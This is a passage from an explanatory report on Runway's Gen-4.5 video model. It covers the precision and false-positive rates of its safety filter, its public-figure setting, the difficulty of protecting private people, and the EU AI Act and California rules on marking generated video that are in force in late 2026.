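| False-positive rate | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| F1 score | 83% | 70% |

The F1 score combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Ghadiyaram doesn't give the precision, but it follows from the other two:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.83 \times 0.88}{1.76 - 0.83} \approx 79\%$$

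About one flagged item in five was therefore harmless, and 12% of the harmful items got through. These figures also imply that roughly 10% of the test material was harmful, probably a much higher share than in ordinary use. If only one request in 100 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about three quarters of the flagged items would be harmless. A filmmaker whose innocent prompt gets blocked has probably run into this problem and can reasonably reword the prompt.

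#### Public figures and private people

Ghadiyaram wrote that Runway had built safeguards to stop users from generating "known personalities". Developers can adjust these through a setting called the "public figure threshold", which is set to "low" in a Cloudflare example that prompts for a press conference with several speakers. Cloudflare doesn't explain what "low" does, but it probably makes the filter less strict, since an overcautious filter would block a harmless scene like this. Because developers can change the setting, a clip made through a developer's app may not have passed the same filter settings as one made on Runway's website.

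Private individuals are harder to protect than famous people. Software can compare a face with a list of celebrities, but it can't determine from a photograph whether a private person agreed to appear in a video. The ban on using people's likenesses without permission therefore depends largely on users' honesty and on complaints after the fact.

Deception is difficult to screen for too, because it often depends on what someone does with a clip after downloading it. A harmless clip of a flooded street, made for a film, becomes misleading if someone adds a caption naming a real town. The crisis-video study by Liang and colleagues used about 1,800 clips from Gen-4.5, which gives an idea of how much Runway's controls allow. It shows that Gen-4.5 will readily generate realistic crisis footage from a real first frame. It doesn't test how well the filters resist attack, because the researchers were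 not trying to get past them.

### Labelling law in December 2026

Both the European Union and California now require providers to mark generated video. Their duties start on different dates and fall on different people.

| In force from | Law | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Professional users | Disclose deepfakes |
| 30 September 2026 | California's AI Transparency Act, as amended | All providers of generative AI open to Californians | Include a hidden disclosure and offer a free checking tool |
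| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems already on sale before 2 August | Mark outputs in machine-readable form |
| 1 January 2027 | California's AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect and show records of origin, and not knowingly remove them |
| 1 January 2027 | California's SB 1050 | Advertisers | Disclose synthetic performers |

#### The European Union

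The AI Act's marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, gave systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Gen-4.5 came out in December 2025, so the later deadline applied to it.

Article 50(2) requires a mark that software can read, such as a C2PA record, rather than a visible logo. Clips in circulation before 2 August don't need to be marked, though Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission recommends it where technically feasible. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code with practical steps for providers and users. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,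 whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg.

The duty on people who publish clips is narrower. It covers those who use an AI system professionally, and for video it concerns deepfakes. The act defines a deepfake as generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A studio that uses Gen-4.5 to show a real mayor opening a bakery must disclose that the clip is artificial. A clip of an invented baker in an invented shop probably doesn't count as a deepfake. Films, satire and other evidently creative works that contain deepfakes still need a disclosure, but it can take a form that doesn't spoil the work. Someone who posts a clip purely as a hobby has no duty under this article.

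The extra time for older systems applied only to the provider's mark. A professional who published a deepfake in October 2026 already had to disclose it, even if the file contained no mark.

The July amendments also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, with a grace period that ended on 2 December. The ban covers systems designed to produce such material. Steptoe explains that it also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, unless the provider has reasonable and sufficient safeguards. So Runway's filters now affect its legal position in Europe as well as its compliance with its own policy.

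#### California

California's AI disclosure rules for providers took effect on 2 August 2026. At first they covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, and providers had to offer users a visible label. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes that version. On 30 September, an amendment called SB 1000 removed both the user threshold and the visible label requirement, so guides from the summer are out of date on these points.

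Under the amended text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, a provider such as Runway must put a hidden disclosure in every generated video, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The system and version details should make it easier to trace a clip to Gen-4.5 in particular, and not just to Runway.

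The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. That standard is hard to meet with C2PA metadata alone, because an ordinary file conversion can delete the metadata. Providers could argue over what is "technically feasible", but one that also embeds a durable watermark would have a much stronger case that it complies.

Runway must also give the public a free tool that checks whether its systems made or altered a clip. It can direct people to another organization's tool instead, as long as that tool meets the same requirements and is easy to find from Runway's interface. FAXTR reports that Runway has its own checking page. Only public authorities can sue, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation that lasts 30 days could cost $150,000.

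From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must tell viewers when a record identifies a clip as AI-generated. They also must not knowingly strip the record, as far as technically feasible, according to the text of a second amendment, AB 2713, on CalMatters. If platforms comply, a missing record will be better evidence that Gen-4.5 didn't make a clip, though people could still remove records before uploading.

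The Transparency Act doesn't require an ordinary person who posts a clip to label it. Advertisers will have a separate duty under SB 1050, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). If an advertisement published in California prominently features a realistic artificial person, it must show a clear notice near that person long enough for a reasonable consumer to see and understand it. The bakery advertisement would need one if Gen-4.5 generated a fictional baker. If the clip depicts a real, identifiable baker, SB 1050 doesn't apply, but Runway's policy requires that person's permission.
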